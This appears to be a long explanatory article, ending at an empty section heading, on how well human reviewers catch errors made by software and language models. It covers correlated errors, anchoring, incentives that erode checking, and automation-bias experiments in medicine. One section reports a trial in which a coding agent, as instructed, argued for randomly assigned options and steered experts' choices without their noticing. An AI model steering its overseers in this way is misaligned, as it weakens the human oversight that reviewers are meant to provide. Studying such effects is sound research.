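Missing evidence produces shared errors only if both the person and the machine lack it. In *Comparison of Diagnostic Performance in Mammography Assessment*, radiologists could also consult earlier mammograms and the patient's symptoms, and they did better than image-only software on lesions that were "invisible" in the image.

A machine can also learn people's mistakes. If software learns to judge benefit claims from caseworkers' past decisions, and caseworkers often misread one kind of payslip, the software will learn the misreading as the right answer. Language models learn medicine largely from text that people wrote, so they may absorb the same rules of thumb that mislead clinicians, as Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) warned in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger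 and colleagues (2025) cite the example of language models repeating unfounded beliefs about race and disease. A physician who learned the same beliefs is unlikely to correct the model.

Sometimes the same cue misleads both a person and a machine. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios to complete. If the soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, people and models correctly answer that the soup gets warmer. If the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, the soup gets colder, but both often choose "warmer". People in a second group tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same question again, so inattention doesn't explain the human errors.

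People and machines also fail on the same cases when both have seen few like them. People find it harder to tell apart faces from groups they seldom meet. *Differences between the perception and the recognition of cross-race faces* set out to test one explanation, that people remember familiar kinds of faces by many distinguishing features and unfamiliar kinds mainly by features typical of the group. Roddel (2026) reports in *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* that face-recognition systems are also less accurate on races underrepresented in their training data. If a system and a reviewer have both seen few faces from one group, they may therefore accept the same false match. A reviewer who grew up among that group would be more likely to notice the mistake.

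People and machines may fail on mostly different cases, because many errors have causes that affect only one of them. A physician may be tired, or may think too readily of a disease seen in a recent patient. A language model may invent a fact, or change its answer when the same findings appear in a different order. Amoei and colleagues thought it plausible that these different weaknesses would lead to errors on different cases, but wanted hospitals to check. They also warned that errors of the same kind need not fall on the same cases. For instance, clinicians and language models both anchor on first impressions, but what a model anchors on probably depends on how someone wrote the prompt.

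An experiment with abstract puzzles supports that warning. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compared people with two reasoning models on 400 tasks from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which require inferring a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. The most common error for both people and models was basing the rule on the wrong feature. In one puzzle, the correct rule was to turn the odd shape out red, but many people coloured the rightmost shape instead, which fits only the first two of the three examples. However, people and models often found different tasks hard.

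### Cancers that radiologists and software both miss

Jiang and colleagues tested whether cancers that radiologists overlook are also harder for software to detect. They used 729 cancers from an Australian screening programme. Each patient had an earlier mammogram that two radiologists had independently read as normal. Experts reviewed those earlier images and classified about a quarter of the cancers as missed, meaning the cancer was visible but nobody had acted on it.

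The better of two AI models found 83% of the cancers that radiologists had missed and 90% of the rest. The other found 80% and 87%. Both models were about 1.6 times as likely to fail on a cancer the radiologists had missed as on one they had not. A different measure of difficulty gave a similar result. Two radiologists separately marked the location of each cancer, and the better model failed on 4.5% of cancers where their marks matched almost perfectly and 9.2% where they matched poorly.

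The same cancers thus tended to be hard for both radiologists and software, but the software found about four in five of those that two radiologists had overlooked. Jiang and colleagues concluded that adding AI as a third reader could improve screening. A later study, *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, used 9,843 readings by 39 readers to look for features common to the cancers on which people and AI differed. If such features exist, a clinic could use them to predict which cancers a second reader is likely to catch.

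### Diagnoses that physicians and language models both miss

Zöller and colleagues compared physicians with language models on 2,133 written case descriptions from an online training platform. Physicians had submitted 40,762 answers, each with one or more possible diagnoses. Five language models received the same information and were asked to list the five most likely diagnoses. An answer counts as a miss here if the correct diagnosis is not on the list.

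The best model missed the correct diagnosis in 34% of cases, and an individual physician listed it in about 30% of those. The worst model missed it in 54% of cases, of which a physician caught about 38%. Zöller and colleagues emphasised how often physicians could make up for the models' failures. But physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases, so they would have caught 51% of the models' misses if their errors had been independent of the models' errors. For both models, the published figures imply a correlation (phi) of about 0.3 between physician and model errors.

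The physicians still contributed a lot despite this overlap. The best model alone left the correct diagnosis off its list in 34% of cases, but the model and the physician both left it off in only 24%. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed it in 17%. Physicians could submit a single diagnosis, so some of their misses may be due to shorter lists.

Two models agreed with each other more often than a model agreed with a physician, and the difference was largest when both in the pair were wrong. If a third person settles disagreements, that person never sees a shared error on a yes-or-no question, because two wrong answers always match. But a diagnosis has thousands of possible answers, so a physician and a model can both be wrong and still disagree, which would bring the case to the third person.

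The models date from around 2024 and are much weaker than current ones. The platform's editors also chose cases partly for their teaching value, and may have left out very difficult and very routine ones. Zöller and colleagues therefore thought the gain from combining people and models was probably an upper limit on what hospitals could expect.

### Error consistency on the same trials

Experiments on perception often report error consistency, a measure of how much more often two parties are right or wrong together than their accuracy alone would produce. The correction for accuracy is essential. As *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out, two observers who are each right 95% of the time and err independently will still be right or wrong together on 90.5% of cases. With J as the joint failure rate, error consistency is

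κ = 2(J − eh)/[e(1 − h) + h(1 − e)]

Like phi, κ is 0 when errors are independent. It equals phi when the two error rates are the same and is closer to 0 than phi when they differ.

*LAION-C* (2025) reports error consistency between people and vision models that identified objects in distorted pictures. *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (2025) reports it for 550 trials of a task in which people imagine an object turning. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), two language models working together and a majority of 48 experts judged the same 89 research pitches. The table shows these results with those for the puzzles and the diagnoses. The phi values are calculated from published counts or percentages.

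| Task | People and models | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in distorted pictures (*LAION-C*) | κ from 0.15 to 0.45 | |
| Mental rotation | κ of 0.01 and 0.08 | κ of 0.16 between two groups of people |
| Abstract puzzles (LeGris and colleagues) | rank correlation of success rates from 0.30 to 0.34 | 0.49 to 0.82 between models |
| Medical diagnoses (Zöller and colleagues) | phi of about 0.3 | |
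| Research pitches | phi of about 0.03 | |

The mental rotation values are very uncertain because the model made only 21 errors in 550 trials. One more error shared with people would have raised κ by about 0.05.

A person usually provides a more independent second opinion than another model does. The results on diagnoses and puzzles both support this, although three of the four model versions in the puzzle study were the same model with different amounts of reasoning, which makes agreement between models more likely. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), phi was 0.41 between people and a model and 0.60 between two models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors if they are accurate or come from the same developer. An organisation that replaced its human reviewers with a second strong model might therefore catch fewer errors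 than the second model's accuracy suggests.

Students and language models also show little overlap in which exam questions they find hard. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 models on questions with known difficulty for students, including 667 from the US medical licensing exam. Questions that students found hard were often trivial for the models.

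Low overlap does not by itself make a reviewer valuable. On the research pitches, the models were wrong 33 times and the experts 52 times. Both were wrong together 20 times, close to the 19 or so expected if their errors were independent. But replacing the models' judgements with the experts' would have corrected 13 errors and overturned 32 correct judgements.

Even a modest correlation between human and machine errors can greatly reduce the share of machine errors a reviewer catches when the machine rarely errs. With a phi of 0.1, a reviewer who is wrong on 10% of cases catches only 60% of the errors of a machine that is wrong on 1%.

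### Differences between tasks, models and reviewers

Small changes in a task can alter which models err like people. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) compared people and vision models on pictures with different kinds and degrees of distortion. Convolutional networks erred more like people than vision transformers (a newer design) did when the distortion was mild, but less like people when it was heavy. Some distortions led people and models to name the same wrong object. Still, one person's error on a picture generally predicted another person's error better than it predicted a model's.

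Updating a model can change the overlap too. After Jiang and colleagues adapted their better model to Australian images, it found 83% of the cancers that radiologists had missed, up from about 69%. Evidence on whether stronger models err more like people is mixed. On the everyday scenarios, people were right 71% of the time and the strongest models almost 90%, but some weaker models answered more like people than the strongest models did. On the abstract puzzles, LeGris and colleagues trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors. The classifiers succeeded with the less accurate models but not reliably with the two that were more accurate than people.

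Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found that people and language models made positively correlated errors when forecasting events and the results of social science experiments. Telling the model to focus on factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

Reviewers also differ in how often they agree with machines. In *The influence of face recognition ability and race* (2026), Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues compared six face-recognition systems with nearly 4,000 people who took a standard test of face recognition. People and systems generally agreed about which faces looked alike, but people with high test scores matched the systems' judgements at least 15% more often, according to Roddel. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) reports that the systems differed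 in how closely they agreed with people, and that agreement sometimes depended on whether the faces were Black or white.

Skilled people may agree with a good system about similarity more often simply because both are right more often, so their agreement does not establish that they make the same errors. The result does show that a high rate of agreement is not evidence of a careless reviewer. It does not show how many of a system's false matches a skilled reviewer would reject.

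The diagnosis data come closer to answering that question. When Zöller and colleagues combined the answers of five physicians, the group missed the correct diagnosis in 22% of cases, compared with 49% for one physician. In the cases that a model missed, the group listed the correct diagnosis 55% to 65% of the time, up from 30% to 38% for one physician. If the errors had been independent, the group would have listed it 78% of the time. Phi did not fall (it was about 0.3 to 0.4) because the cases that five physicians missed were often hard for the models too. Better reviewers caught many more errors, but fewer than their accuracy alone would suggest.

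### When the reference answer is a human consensus

All these measurements depend on a reference answer that counts as correct. This is often the consensus of human experts, as it was for the retinal photographs in the study by Raghu and colleagues. If the machine and the reviewer make the same mistake as the experts, both are scored as correct, and the data don't show the shared error.

Suppose a machine and a reviewer each get 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases wrong, and 40 of these errors are shared. The true catch rate is 60%, and the true phi is 0.33. An expert panel sets the reference answers and makes the same mistake on 30 of the 40 shared cases, but is right on all other cases. A study using these answers records only 70 errors for each party, 10 of them shared, so it reports a catch rate of 86% and a phi of 0.08.

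The measured catch rate is also too high if the machine is right on a case that the panel and the reviewer both get wrong. The study records this as a machine error that the reviewer caught, when the reviewer would have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

Random mistakes in the reference answers have the opposite effect on the correlation. If a clerk enters the wrong reference answer for a case that both parties got right, both seem to have failed. Suppose the machine and the reviewer each err on 10% of yes-or-no cases, independently of each other. If 2% of the reference answers are wrong at random, phi will appear to be about 0.12 instead of 0.

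A larger panel removes much of the random error, but its members may all find the same cases hard. Machine judgements can also be consistent but wrong. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), 60% of two language models' errors as judges were on items where their judgements were highly consistent, although consistent judgements were much more likely to be right overall. In the diagnosis study, the case writers supplied the correct answers and a board of medical professionals checked them. A mistaken belief shared by physicians and language models could therefore have counted as correct.

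Laboratory tests or later outcomes can provide a more independent reference answer, but they may not exist for every case. Jiang and colleagues used cancers confirmed by tissue samples, so the reference did not depend on anyone's reading of the mammogram. But doctors take a tissue sample only after someone suspects cancer. Screening had eventually found all the cancers in the data, and none were known to have been diagnosed between screening appointments. The cancers hardest to see on a mammogram, which radiologists and software are most likely to miss together, were the least likely to be included.

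## How seeing the machine's output changes the reviewer's judgement

The people in those comparisons answered without seeing the machine's output. In many workplaces, a caseworker opens a claim with the software's decision already on the screen. The caseworker's judgement may then move towards that decision, including on claims the software got wrong. If it does, the catch rate falls below what answers given without the output would predict. The caseworker may still become more accurate on average, which makes the lower catch rate easy to overlook.

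### Where the idea of anchoring comes from

Tversky and Kahneman described anchoring in 1974. In one experiment, they spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 and rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then what the percentage was. Participants who saw 10 guessed 25% on average, and those who saw 65 guessed 45%. A 55-point difference on the wheel therefore moved the average guess by 20 points, or about 36% of the difference, although the wheel had nothing to do with Africa. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from a value they have just considered, adjust away from it, and stop too soon.

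Professionals anchor too. In a 2006 experiment by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, judges threw rigged dice before sentencing a shoplifter. Those who rolled a low number gave an average of five months, compared with eight for those who rolled a high number. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents anchored on a manipulated listing price as heavily as students did. The students admitted the price had influenced them, but the agents largely denied it.

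Starting from a known value is often reasonable. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, gives the example of a buyer making an offer on a four-bedroom house, who can start from the sale price of the three-bedroom house next door and add something for the extra bedroom. Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman argued in 2015 that anchoring can be the best strategy once the effort of thinking is taken into account. Each adjustment tends to improve the estimate less than the one before, so at some point another adjustment isn't worth the effort, even if the estimate is still too close to the starting value. By this reasoning, a caseworker with forty claims to finish by five o'clock should stay closer to the software's answers than one with four.

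### How an output affects a review

Suppose the software reads a claimant's monthly income as $1,400, and a caseworker working alone would have put it at $1,700. After seeing the software's figure, the caseworker may settle on an amount in between, such as $1,610.

The caseworker may instead treat 1,400 as a claim to confirm. They then stop looking once they find a payslip that fits the figure, and see one that doesn't fit as an exception. Rastogi and colleagues proposed in 2022 that people who have seen an AI's decision stop exploring other explanations. Stopping is easier when the machine's answer comes with reasons.

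Or the caseworker may not open the payslips at all. This differs from the shift in the estimate because the caseworker never sees the evidence that would have exposed the error. Searching less can lead to what research on automation calls an omission error, where a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, or a commission error, where the person adopts a wrong output without checking it.

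All of these effects lower the catch rate, but they appear in different data. A shift appears in the numbers reviewers enter, a search for supporting reasons appears in their explanations, and reduced searching appears in how long they take and which documents they open.

### Averaging two estimates

The shift is the easiest of these effects to model. If the reviewer gives the machine's estimate a weight a and their own a weight of 1 − a, then

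final estimate = (1 − a) × own estimate + a × machine's estimate

Psychologists measure a, which they call the weight of advice, by dividing the distance the reviewer moved by the distance between the two estimates. The caseworker who moved from 1,700 to 1,610 after seeing 1,400 gave the software a weight of 90/300, or 0.3. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites average weights of about 0.3 in experiments on advice, about 0.45 for advice from algorithms, and 0.54 for general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI.

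The errors combine in the same proportions as the estimates. Suppose the reviewer's own errors and the machine's are independent and have the same standard deviation, s. The covariance of the final error with the machine's error is then as², and the standard deviation of the final error is s√((1 − a)² + a²). Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

correlation between final error and machine's error = a/√((1 − a)² + a²)

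If the reviewer's errors start out independent of the machine's, the final correlation between them is 0.39 when a, the weight the reviewer gives the machine's output, is 0.3, and 0.71 when a is 0.5. So moving less than a third of the way towards the machine is enough to make the errors correlate substantially. The correlation is higher if the original errors also overlap. With an initial correlation of 0.3, a weight of 0.3 produces a final correlation of 0.61.

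Yet the average has smaller errors than either estimate alone, because the two sets of errors partly cancel. The standard deviation of the error falls by 24% at a weight of 0.3 and by 29% at 0.5.

To see what this does to the catch rate, suppose the estimates decide a yes-or-no question, such as whether an income is below a limit. Suppose also that errors are normally distributed and the true value is always one standard deviation from the limit. Working alone, the reviewer and the machine would each put 16% of cases on the wrong side.

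| Weight on the machine (a) | Correlation with machine's error | Final error rate | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16% | 84% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.39 | 9% | 78% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 8% | 67% | 3% |
| 0.7 | 0.92 | 9% | 47% | 1% |
| 1 | 1 | 16% | 0% | 0% |

Weights of 0.3 and 0.7 give the same final error rate, but the catch rate is 78% at 0.3 and 47% at 0.7. So an organisation can't work out the catch rate from its reviewers' accuracy when they can see the output. At a weight of 0.5, reviewers make the right decision in 92% of cases but correct only 67% of the machine's errors.

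As with shared errors, the harm depends on how the organisation uses the review. At a weight of 0.5, a reviewer who makes the final decision is wrong half as often as one who never sees the output. If the reviewer serves only as a check, the same weight raises the rate of errors that get through from 2.5% to 5.2% of cases.

### Altered risk scores and tumour cell estimates

An older pair of online experiments used COMPAS, software that many US state courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Participants read descriptions of 40 real defendants and gave each one a risk score. The researchers showed one group COMPAS scores lowered by three points and the other group scores raised by three, keeping all scores between 0 and 10. The first group gave defendants an average score of 3.88 and the second 5.96. The displayed scores differed by at most six points, so the participants'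 average scores differed by more than a third as much. Both groups judged the same defendants, so the difference came from the displayed scores. However, the participants were online workers without a judge's training or responsibility.

In the other experiment, 225 participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and some saw each defendant's real COMPAS score. COMPAS itself was right for 65% of the defendants. Participants were right 54.2% of the time without the score and 51.0% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. A written warning about the software's possible bias made no significant difference either. The researchers suspected that people and COMPAS make similar errors, which would leave little to gain from combining them. That doesn't explain why participants who saw the score got no closer to the 65% they could have reached by copying COMPAS, but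 people often under-use good advice. A score can evidently move people's estimates without making their decisions more accurate.

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need to know this before they test a tumour's DNA. The experts first assessed 20 images alone. Two weeks later, they assessed the same images with an AI's estimate in view. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images. The AI was a working cell detector, accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on many of the others.

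Showing the AI's figure made the experts more accurate on average. Without time pressure, their average distance from the correct percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points, and with time pressure it fell from 15.3 to 12.2.

To count cases of automation bias, Rosbach and colleagues used a cut-off of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, the expert switched to the AI's side of the cut-off after first disagreeing with it. The switch corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. Those 38 cases give the published automation bias rate of 7%, close to the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical fields.

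The 7% is a share of all estimates, and in most of those the AI could not have misled anyone. A catch rate is a share of the AI's errors. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the cut-off in 140 of the 560 estimates, it would have drawn experts away from a correct answer in 27% of its errors. The catch rate would also have to count the errors that experts made alone in the first round and repeated in the second.

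Time pressure did not change how often experts adopted a wrong answer. They did so in 19 of 280 estimates both with and without the countdown. But when they did, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With so few cases, this comparison is only suggestive.

Rosbach and colleagues also fitted the averaging model to all 560 estimates. The AI's figure had a weight of 0.44, and the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55. The AI's weight was 0.41 without time pressure and 0.48 with it, which fits the view that people adjust less when time or mental effort is limited. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, while those who felt more confident in their aided answers relied on it more.

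The weight of 0.44 probably overstates the AI's influence. Because the AI and the expert were estimating the same true percentage, an expert whose first estimate was far off would tend to land nearer the truth on a second attempt, and so nearer the AI's figure, even without seeing it. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without the AI, so we can't separate this effect from anchoring. Some of the 67 changes of side may also be ordinary inconsistency. The altered COMPAS scores avoid the problem because the researchers chose the displayed number.

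### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) starts from the common assumption that an expert who hands work to an AI agent still makes the decisions that matter. The paper behind it, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes a randomised trial involving a longer professional task. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effect of a policy or treatment, worked with the coding agent Claude Code on data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate whether an advisory programme had raised the farms' productivity, and recommend rolling it out or ending it.

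*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices in the analysis, each with two defensible options. Analysts could measure output per hectare or per unit of operating cost. They could adjust for differences in productivity level between farms or compare changes over time. They could assess all member farms or only those in the programme, and weight farms equally or by production. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the participant's agent would favour. The agent had instructions to make an honest case for that option without altering the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants didn't know about the coin flips.

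On the four analytical choices, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option if the agent favoured it than if the agent favoured the alternative. The same difference would appear if participants followed the agent on 72% of the choices and made the rest independently.

The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, and it was not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four earlier choices predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. A manager who reviewed only the recommendation would therefore see a conclusion that the earlier choices had largely determined.

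Much of the influence seems to have come through the agent's arguments. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent stated its preference before the participant took a position in 77% of decisions. In 39% of decisions, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. When explaining their choices later, 77% of participants repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. As with the estate agents, asking reviewers whether the machine influenced them is not a reliable way to find out.

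These figures measure how much the agent influenced participants, not how often they caught errors, because both options were defensible and following the agent was not a mistake. Analysts might resist more firmly if they could prove an answer wrong. The agent was unusually persistent in arguing its case because it had been instructed to take a side. According to KIberblick, the researchers also acknowledged that the trial used a single task with synthetic data, that the participants were new to farming, and that almost a third had no more than two years of experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had started.

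凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with the agent's help. As in the averaging model, the work got better while the analysts' judgements became less independent of the machine.

The analysts' judgements also became less independent of one another. KIberblick reports that an agent without an assigned preference chose the same five options in 91% of test runs. If two analysts work with that agent and one checks the other's work, they may agree only because the agent persuaded both.

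### Less checking when errors are rare

Reviewers may search less even if the machine's output doesn't persuade them, because the more often they find it right, the less reason they have to look closely. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises a model by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of paying reviewers to check the machine's work. If the organisation can't observe effort directly, it has to reward results. When the machine rarely errs, the results are nearly as good without any checking, so keeping reviewers vigilant costs more as the machine improves.

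Yin, Su and Li (2026) extend the argument in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, a reviewer chooses how much effort to spend on a case. Effort raises the chance of catching an error, and a reviewer who makes no effort submits the machine's answer. In a simple version, the chance of a catch equals effort, x, on a scale from 0 to 1, and effort costs the reviewer x²/2 dollars. If the agency pays R dollars for each correct final decision, effort x raises expected pay by R × e × x, because effort matters only when the machine is wrong, which happens with probability e. The reviewer does best by setting x to R × e, so the catch rate is also R × e, up to a maximum of 100%.

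The table applies this to a payment of 5 dollars per correct decision.

| Machine error rate (e) | Catch rate | Errors that get through, per 1,000 cases | Payment needed for a 50% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 75% | 37.5 | 3.33 dollars |
| 10% | 50% | 50 | 5 dollars |
| 5% | 25% | 37.5 | 10 dollars |
| 1% | 5% | 9.5 | 50 dollars |

Improving the machine's error rate from 15% to 10% makes the final decisions worse. The machine makes a third fewer errors, but the reviewer misses 50% of them instead of 25%. This is why a manager in Bastani and Cachon's model may prefer a less reliable machine. As the error rate falls below 10%, fewer errors get through because the machine makes fewer, though the reviewer contributes almost nothing. At an error rate of 1%, the agency would have to pay $50 per correct decision to keep the catch rate at 50%, and nearly all of that money would go to decisions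 the machine had already got right.

Yin and colleagues proved that when payments are proportional to accuracy, the expected payment needed to sustain any given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/e. More elaborate payment rules based only on accuracy can't remove the problem, although the payment may grow more slowly. Both models leave out professional pride, fear of a lawsuit and concern for the claimant, any of which could keep a reviewer checking. They also assume that reviewers know how often the machine errs.

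Reviewers may well be mistaken about that. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers who divide limited time between doing each project well and finishing more projects. If the workers judge the AI's ability correctly, a better AI always improves their combined output. If they overrate it, they put too little effort into each project, and over some range a better AI makes the combined output worse. Experience may not correct the belief. Qi and Wang cite a model by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, partly because they check too few of its decisions.

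These are theories of how people allocate effort. A direct test would give reviewers the same errors at different frequencies and compare the catch rates. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) offers some related evidence from 20 professionals who worked on a data science assessment with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the assessment but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the work into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, but finished less. Participants chose how much to delegate, however, so weaker participants may have delegated more and also been worse at spotting errors.

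### Anchoring or rational updating?

Collins objects to describing all this as bias. If an adviser is usually right, a sensible person gives the advice weight and will sometimes be wrong as a result. Collins cites an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a course. The researchers told workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice examples that matched this figure, but the AI was about 60% accurate in the main task. When the AI was wrong, workers who saw its prediction did worse than workers who didn't. Rastogi and colleagues attributed this to anchoring bias. Collins argues that the workers were using information they had every reason to believe, and that the same reliance made them more accurate when the AI was right.

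The objection is correct but incomplete. If the reviewer's and the machine's errors are independent, the weight on the machine's estimate that minimises the final error is the reviewer's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. This weight is 0.5 if the two are equally accurate and 0.8 if the machine's errors are half as large as the reviewer's. The weights of 0.3 to 0.54 that Rosbach and colleagues cite are therefore not excessive for a machine at least as accurate as its user. In the pathology experiment, the AI's figure influenced experts less when it was further from the truth than their own, as one would expect if they could partly recognise bad advice.

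Some observations can distinguish anchoring from rational updating. A number from a wheel or a pair of dice deserves no weight, so any effect it has on a reviewer's judgement is anchoring. A rational reviewer also gives an output less weight after learning that it is less accurate, while an anchored one may barely react. The order in which a reviewer sees the evidence and the output shouldn't affect a rational conclusion. If reviewers who record their own answer first end up further from the machine's answer than those who see the output first, and both groups end up with the same information, then updating can't explain the whole difference.

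Randomly assigning the output, as in the COMPAS experiment and the Anthropic trial, proves that the output influenced people, but not that they were wrong to rely on it. The participants didn't know it was random, so they might reasonably have believed that the score or the agent's preference reflected real knowledge. Results under time pressure don't prove it either, because a reviewer with less time has a weaker estimate of their own and should rely more on the machine.

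The catch rate falls under both explanations because the reviewer doesn't know in advance which outputs are wrong, so any weight they give the machine's output to benefit from its correct answers also pulls them towards its mistakes. Rastogi and colleagues tested several ways of reducing reliance, such as giving workers more time when the AI was unsure. Collins points out that whatever made workers follow fewer wrong predictions also made them follow fewer right ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed. In the expected-cost model, this means that the catch rate and the wrongful override rate rose together.

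Rational updating can reduce the catch rate to zero. Suppose a caseworker working alone is right on 92% of claims and equally sure of every answer. The software is right on 95%, its errors are independent of the caseworker's, and grants and refusals are equally common. When the two disagree, the odds are 19 to 11.5 that the software is right, so the caseworker should always accept the software's answer. The caseworker's accuracy then rises from 92% to 95%, but the catch rate falls from 92% to zero, so the agency pays for a review that never changes a decision.

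Real caseworkers are surer of some answers than others, and should overrule the software when their own evidence is strong enough. That evidence has to be stronger as the software improves. When the software's error rate is 5%, caseworkers' own evidence must make them more than 95% sure, and when it is 1%, more than 99% sure. Even reviewers who examine every document would therefore let through a larger share of the software's errors as those errors became rarer. If the caseworker with 92% accuracy decided without seeing the output, their answer would differ from the software's on 92% of its errors, and the agency would at least know which claims to check again.

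## Expert reviewers tested with wrong machine outputs

To measure how many errors reviewers catch when they can see the machine's output, researchers must show them wrong outputs. In the full version of such an experiment, reviewers judge the same cases with no output, with a correct output and with a wrong one. Decisions made with wrong outputs give the catch rate, those made with correct outputs give the wrongful override rate, and those made with no output provide a baseline.

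Suppose an agency mixes 100 wrong software decisions into a set of old claims whose right answers it knows. Caseworkers who see the software's decisions get 70 of those 100 claims right, a catch rate of 70%. Caseworkers who don't see them get 92 right, which means that showing the decisions lowers accuracy on these claims by 22 points. Both groups judge the same claims, so differences in difficulty can't explain the gap.

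The source of the wrong outputs also affects what an experiment measures. If the researcher invents them for randomly chosen cases, those cases are no harder on average than the others, so the experiment measures anchoring without correlated errors. If the researcher uses errors the machine actually made, the catch rate reflects both. Few experiments have every part of this design.

### Physicians given flawed advice from a language model

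Qazi and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from the language model GPT-4o as well as conventional resources. Half received error-free recommendations, and the other half received recommendations that contained deliberate errors for three of the six cases.

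Three physicians graded the participants' diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group an answer came from. The average score was 84.9% in the group given error-free recommendations and 73.3% in the group given flawed ones, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second, an adjusted difference of 18 points.

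These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained an error. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was twice the average loss, and the physicians' catch rate was about 62%, or 54% using the adjusted difference. This estimate assumes that the flawed cases were no harder than the rest. It would be too low if the errors also made physicians distrust the correct recommendations.

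Physicians didn't have to use the model, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group did. Advice that a physician never opened could not mislead them. If the physicians who didn't use the model did as well as the error-free group, those who used it caught only about half of the errors.

The trial had no group without recommendations, so the 14 and 18 points measure the difference between wrong and correct advice, and part of that difference may be because the correct advice helped. The trial also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the harm from wrong advice, only that physicians were still vulnerable after 20 hours of training.

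### False aneurysms on brain scans

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) used real errors made by a commercial program that marks possible aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. The researchers selected ten scans with a false mark and ten with only correct marks. Nine radiologists read all 20 scans twice, once with the marks and once without, at least four weeks apart.

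A radiologist who recommends no further examination of a falsely marked spot has caught the error. The table shows how often this happened, with 30 readings per group in each condition.

| Readers | No follow-up recommended, marks hidden | No follow-up recommended, marks shown |
|---|---|---|
| Three residents with a year or less of neuroradiology | 67% | 27% |
| Three board-certified radiologists | 63% | 60% |
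| Three board-certified neuroradiologists | 63% | 70% |
| All nine | 64% | 52% |

The residents account for the whole decline. Their extra recommendations were all for another MRI scan, which takes time and worries the patient but is less risky than the alternative, an X-ray examination that requires a catheter in the artery. Correct marks also helped the residents most. They found 69% of the real aneurysms without the program and all of them with it, while the neuroradiologists already found 94% without it. All three groups read faster with the marks, by about a quarter on average.

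The procedure encouraged reliance on the program. Before starting, the radiologists saw five examples in which it was right, and they were told to look at its marks before the scan itself. The experiment tested only false marks. Many of the radiologists assumed that the program would rarely miss an aneurysm and worried little about misses, so they might have caught its error less often on a scan where it had missed one.

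### Radiographers and a weak AI

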